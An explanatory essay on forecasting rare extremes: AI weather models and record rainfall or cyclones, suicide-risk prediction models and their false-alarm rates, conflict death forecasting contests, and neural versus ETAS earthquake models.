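Weather that breaks a local record may have precedents elsewhere in a global model's training data. In April 2024, Dubai had about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, had both forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

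A model could have done this by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai or by learning from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To find out which, they gave GraphCast further training on an archive in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. They left Dubai's own history unchanged. The new version still predicted the storm and its winds, but its rainfall forecast fell to just above 30 millimetres, so the original had evidently relied on storms from other places.

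GraphCast did much worse on the most extreme storms of this type worldwide. For five storms that each produced more than 90 millimetres of rain, its five-day forecasts peaked at between 30 and 60 millimetres, even though its training data included a storm that produced 126. Having few examples to learn from may not be the only reason. FuXi predicted only about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead, but 44 one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in both cases, so Sun and colleagues attribute most of the difference to smoothing.

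This helps explain why the studies reached different results. The heat records of 2022 were new to particular places and months, but the models' training data may have included similar heatwaves elsewhere. FourCastNet's training data contained no strong tropical cyclones from any ocean. AI ensembles can therefore beat a physics-based model on local records and still be unable to forecast a type of storm missing from the whole archive.

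Tropical cyclones also show that a model can train on examples of extremes and still forecast them poorly if the examples are inaccurate. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. For 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave better probabilities for the cyclone's position than the physics ensemble did in about 90% of cases. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis. ERA5 makes cyclone winds too weak, and the AI models' winds remained closer to ERA5's than to those in the HRES analysis, even after further training on that analysis.

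*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google system trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as the usual weather data. It predicted cyclone intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model with a much finer grid. It has run live since June 2025. Other parts of the design may have helped, but the result suggests that AI's weakness on cyclone winds came largely from its training data.

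### How much researchers agree on

Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies in November. The studies largely agreed that AI models mostly do better than physics-based ones on temperature extremes within the range of the training data, and on the paths of tropical cyclones. Results for heavy rain were mixed. Physics-based models generally did better at predicting how intense an event would be, and at forecasting record-breaking events.

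The conclusion about records is the least secure. Only a few of the 73 studies examined records, and nearly all of those used deterministic models. The review also left out preprints, so it did not include the October results on AI ensembles.

Combining AI forecasts with physics-based models brought some of the largest and most consistent gains. For the 2023 floods in northern China, for example, researchers fed Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecast into a detailed physics-based model. This extended useful warnings of 400 millimetres of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5. The physics-based model supplied the local detail that AI forecasts tend to smooth away.

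### Data, feedback and measurement

The cyclone experiment is the clearest support so far for the data view, because the model lost its skill at forecasting strong cyclones when they were removed from its training data. The Dubai result shows that examples from far away can make up for missing local ones if the same process produces them. It is harder to learn about coups in Chad from coups elsewhere, because nobody can tell which coups have the same causes as reliably as meteorologists can identify storms of the same type from their structure and physics.

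Developers could test each change on years of stored weather without waiting for new storms. This fast feedback helped them notice that training with squared error flattened peaks, and replace it with methods that produce ensembles. But feedback only corrects errors that the reference data reveal. If those data understate cyclone winds, a model trained on them gets a good score for reproducing winds that are too weak.

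Forecasts of extreme weather are far easier to evaluate than forecasts of coups, because weather that is rare in any one place can still be common across the world, although many local records come from the same heatwave. Still, researchers using largely the same public forecasts reached opposite conclusions about how well AI predicts record heat, because they chose different cases, scores and data on what actually happened.

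## Do large datasets make suicide, war and earthquakes predictable?

Hospitals, conflict researchers and seismologists have kept records for decades, and their largest datasets have millions of entries, but very few of those entries record a suicide, a new war or a major earthquake. If forecasts are poor only because researchers have seen too few of these events, forecasts should improve as more events accumulate. If the records leave out something important, better measurement should help even without more events. If neither helps, the events are more likely to be unpredictable.

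Each field also has a simple method that an elaborate model should beat: a checklist for suicide, last year's death toll for war, and a formula for aftershocks for earthquakes.

### Suicide and self-harm

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies that used machine learning to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 such events, mostly from health records, insurance claims and national registers.

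A suicide prediction model's sensitivity is the share of people who later die by suicide whom it flags as high risk. Its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, these models had an average sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%.

Even with a specificity of 95%, the model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people leave psychiatric hospitals and 500 of them (0.5%) die by suicide within a year. The model flags 225 of those 500, along with 5% of the other 99,500, which is 4,975 people. Only 4.3% of the people it flags die by suicide, which means about 22 false alarms for every correct flag. The model classed the other 275 people who died as low risk.

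The next table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to groups with different yearly base rates, which Spittal and colleagues took from earlier research.

| Event and group | Events per 100,000 people | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 10 | 4.5 | 5,000 | 0.09% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 500 | 225 | 4,975 | 4.3% |
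| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2,000 | 900 | 4,900 | 15.5% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16,000 | 7,200 | 4,200 | 63% |

A shortcut for this calculation is the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.45 / 0.05 = 9. An alarm multiplies the odds of the event by this ratio. For people leaving a psychiatric hospital, the odds rise from 1:199 to 9:199, which is again a probability of 4.3%.

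Raising the sensitivity to 90% to catch more of the deaths, with the same specificity, would still mean that only 8.3% of alarms in that group were correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the original sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.8%.

The design of some studies hides this problem. In a case-control study, researchers select people who have harmed themselves and compare them with people who have not, often in similar numbers. Cansel and colleagues used a model based on blood counts to identify which of 218 people in Turkey had attempted suicide. In that group, 45% had, and about 84% of the model's alarms were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only 11% would be correct in a group with a base rate of 2%. Case-control studies of self-harm also had an average ROC-AUC of 0.93 (0.5 is no better than chance), compared with 0.80 for studies that followed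 patients over time. For suicide, the studies that followed patients averaged 0.69.

A simpler alternative to these models is the risk scale, a list of questions or warning signs that clinicians score. Researchers have developed many such scales over the past 50 years, but the scales predict poorly. Spittal and colleagues concluded that machine learning was no better, though they relied on earlier studies of the scales and did not test both methods on the same patients. They recommend assessing everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering them all effective care, without first sorting them by predicted risk.

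The models have some predictive power. In one study of people who visited mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides in the next 90 days. The usefulness of such a prediction depends on the response to an alarm. Detaining 22 people unnecessarily for each correct alarm would be very hard to justify, but phoning them might be reasonable. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a programme of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective with a sensitivity of only 17%, if specificity was 95%. They object that such a programme would still miss most of the people who go on to harm themselves.

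Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. They reviewed 167 models and found five that predicted well in new groups of patients. They note that someone has to decide who gets scarce treatment, and that clinicians currently use subjective judgment. On this view, a model is worth using if it improves on that judgment, even if most of its alarms are false.

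The two reviews disagree more about what to do with the models than about how accurate they are. When researchers tested models on new patients, the median C index (equivalent to ROC-AUC for a yes-or-no outcome) was 0.81. That is respectable discrimination, but models with this score can still produce the false alarms in the table. The median may also overstate how well the field's models perform, because researchers had tested only 8% of them in this way and may have picked the more promising ones.

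Some of the weakness comes from a shortage of events. The median study in Seyedsalehi and colleagues' review had only 137 people with the outcome, while the median model considered 150 candidate predictors. Researchers also built 41 of the models with balancing methods such as SMOTE, which inflate predicted risks, and corrected the probabilities in only one of them.

But much larger datasets have not clearly helped. Four of the studies in Spittal and colleagues' review each used more than two million records to predict suicide within 90 days. Three had likelihood ratios between 7 and 13, close to the average of 9.9 for all the suicide studies that followed patients over time. The fourth had a ratio of about 850, more than eight times that of any other study in the review. That would be a major advance if other researchers reproduced it, but a single result so far from the rest is weak evidence.

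Better measurement is largely untested, because most models rely on records that hospitals and insurers already keep. Those records may include a diagnosis or a past attempt but not a recent argument or a new suicide plan. Collecting more recent information could also shorten the period a forecast covers. Alarms would then be easier to act on, but the base rate would be lower. About 6.5% of people who leave a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice the usual figure, the share of correct alarms would fall from 58% for a one-year forecast to 30% for a four-week one.

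The suicide research suggests that more of the same records would not be enough to predict suicide. It can't show whether the missing information has simply not been recorded or can't be known in advance.

### Wars that continue

Forecasters of war have an advantage over forecasters of suicide, because wars usually last for many months and recent fighting is a strong clue to what comes next. The best test of how much a model can learn beyond that clue is a contest run by VIEWS, a research project that gives early warning of political violence. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 teams forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts involving a government. Some teams made forecasts for every country, and others for squares about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East.

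The teams gave a range of possible death tolls for each month, with probabilities, and the organisers' main score was CRPS. No deaths occurred in 87% of country-months (one country in one month) or in 99% of the months for individual squares. The organisers also scored several simple rivals on past years, including these three:

| Year | Always forecast zero deaths | Repeat the latest month | Use the past 12 months |
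|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |

These are CRPS values for countries, and lower is better. A forecast of exactly zero is wrong by the number of people killed, so the first column is also the average number of deaths per country each month.

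The method in the last column, called Conflictology, treats a country's 12 most recent monthly death tolls as equally likely outcomes for each month ahead. In 2019 its error was 60% lower than that of always forecasting zero deaths. In 2022 it did slightly worse than that baseline. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, and the previous year's death tolls did not indicate how many people would be killed.

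Forecasts based on past violence can also mislead when fighting subsides. In 2023, a forecast that repeated the latest month scored 679, more than 12 times worse than a forecast of zero. A single extremely bloody month can cause this, because the method projects it over the whole next year.

Elaborate models have had trouble beating these methods. In an earlier VIEWS contest, most entries did worse than a forecast of no change. *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that the combined forecast significantly outperformed the average entry. In the newer contest, teams had to forecast July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. PRIO reported that in February 2025 Conflictology was leading at both the country and local levels, with several of the teams' models close behind.

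One of those models, described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), is good evidence of progress. It first estimates the probability that anyone will die in a given square that month. It then estimates how many deaths there will be, using a component trained only on squares where people did die. If the chance of any deaths is 3%, then 3% of the final forecast consists of possible death tolls and 97% consists of zeros.

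In tests on data from 2018 to 2023, the system beat almost all the simple baseline models on three scores in forecasts up to a year ahead. The differences looked tiny because nearly every square was peaceful, and any sensible model forecasts close to zero for those squares. Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts of varying accuracy to test whether the differences mattered, and found that small differences in score probably reflected sizable differences in quality.

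They traced the gains to regions already affected by conflict. When they ranked the models country by country, the simple models had an advantage in countries without violence, because any warning there worsened the score. The new system clearly performed best when they counted only countries and years in which violence occurred. That comparison is less convincing than the overall scores, because it selects cases by their outcome.

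By October 2017, the training data covered 13,110 squares over 334 months, or about 4.4 million entries. Fewer than about 17,500 of them (0.4%) included deaths, and many of those came from the same long wars. According to Mittermaier and colleagues, current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will begin.

### Wars that break out

A model can do well on continuing wars and still be useless for predicting new ones. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, describes one entry that estimated each country's future deaths from its own past death tolls, so by design it could not predict an outbreak. Even the sophisticated models in the earlier contest tended to miss conflicts that began in previously peaceful places.

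Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, looked for warning signs that don't appear in death tolls. They summarised more than four million newspaper articles with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They then trained another model to predict conflict from changes in the topics. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that they could forecast outbreaks in peaceful countries despite the small number of examples.

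The approach makes sense because news coverage can change before anyone has been killed. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) gives similar evidence for conflicts already under way, where signals in news reports seemed to change before long-term trends in the violence did. Better measurement can therefore improve predictions even without data from more wars.

The false-alarm problem remains. In countries without a recent history of violence, the base rate of an outbreak is below 1%. Even if it were 1%, a warning that multiplied the odds by 10, about as much as the suicide models do, would raise the risk to only 9%. About 10 of every 11 warnings would be false. That might be acceptable for deciding where to send a mediator, but not for deciding whether to evacuate a country's citizens.

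Researchers have also begun to test language models on conflict, but mostly in places where people are already fighting. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) used cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. It counted a case as an escalation if deaths over the next 14 days were more than 30% above the previous two-week level. Escalations occurred in 21% of cases, far more often than new wars break out.

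Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o on 660 cases from 22 countries. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in every case from the countries with the least English-language news coverage. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in every case from the countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five escalations there. A logistic regression that used 11 facts about recent events, but not the country they came from, did better than both models.

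Nemkova concludes that the language models relied on the country's reputation and largely ignored what had just happened there. More reports about the same country would not fix that. But both models date from 2024, and Nemkova gave them no examples to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about the AI systems that matched superforecasters in 2026. It also doesn't concern new wars.

Conflict research supports the data view more than suicide research does, because outbreaks are rare and models do best where violence is already common. It also suggests that some apparent chance comes from missing information. Mittermaier and colleagues cite the motives of key actors as an example.

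### Aftershocks and large earthquakes

Seismologists have an excellent record of small earthquakes but much less data on large ones. Earthquakes generally become about ten times less common with each one-point increase in magnitude, and the world has only about 15 a year of magnitude 7 or more. Centuries may pass between large earthquakes on any one fault, so modern instruments may have recorded only one there, or none.

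The simple rival here is unusually strong. For decades, seismologists have used a model called ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence. It works like a model of an infectious disease, in which each earthquake can trigger others and those can trigger more. A version that leaves out location gives the expected rate of earthquakes at time t as:

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ K × 10^(a(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

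Here μ is the background rate, and the sum covers every past earthquake i, with magnitude Mᵢ and time tᵢ. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the records, and seismologists estimate K, a, c and p from past earthquakes. Larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, and the effect fades with time. If p is 1 and c is very small, the aftershock rate ten days after an earthquake is about a tenth of the rate after one day.

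A neural point process also predicts the rate of earthquakes from earlier ones, but it uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula, so it could in principle learn patterns that ETAS leaves out. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, 2024) compared five such models with ETAS, and none did better. In the earlier test for neural models, information from the test data had leaked into the training data. That test also left out the region's largest earthquake sequence and did not compare the models with the best existing methods.

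This failure differs from the one in suicide research, where the simple method also performed poorly. ETAS is hard to beat because its developers built a strong, regular pattern into its formula. A neural network has to learn that pattern from data before it can improve on ETAS. Stockman attributes the result to current versions of the neural models, so later ones may do better.

Success in forecasting aftershocks does not make the next major earthquake predictable. Suppose ETAS forecasts 1,000 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more over the next week. By the rule of thumb, about 100 of them should reach magnitude 4, ten should reach 5 and one should reach 6. The expected number that reach magnitude 7 is 0.1, so the chance of at least one is about 10%. An emergency service can use these numbers to decide how many crews to keep on duty, but not to work out which town will be hit or on which day.

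Warning people before the first large shock is harder still. If a region has a magnitude 7 earthquake about once a century, the chance of one in any given week is about 1 in 5,200. If a burst of small tremors made such an earthquake a hundred times more likely, the chance would still be under 2%, and more than 98% of evacuations prompted by such bursts would be unnecessary. Italian scientists faced this kind of problem in 2009, when small tremors shook L'Aquila for months before the fatal earthquake.

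Forecasts of earthquakes and war work best because both kinds of event come in clusters. Once a war or an aftershock sequence has started, recent events help a lot in predicting the next ones. A suicide ends the person's record, so models of suicide have to rely on weaker clues, such as diagnoses. Repeated self-harm is easier to forecast, partly because it is much more common.

More sensitive instruments add thousands of small earthquakes to the record without adding any large ones. The extra data may improve aftershock forecasts, but it would help predict large earthquakes only if small ones behave differently before a large one. If a large earthquake starts the same way as a small one, and fine details of the rock and the stress on it determine how far it spreads, seismologists could not tell which tremor will grow even from a perfect list of past earthquakes. They would need to measure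 conditions many kilometres underground, and nobody can yet do that in enough detail to find out whether such measurements would make prediction possible.
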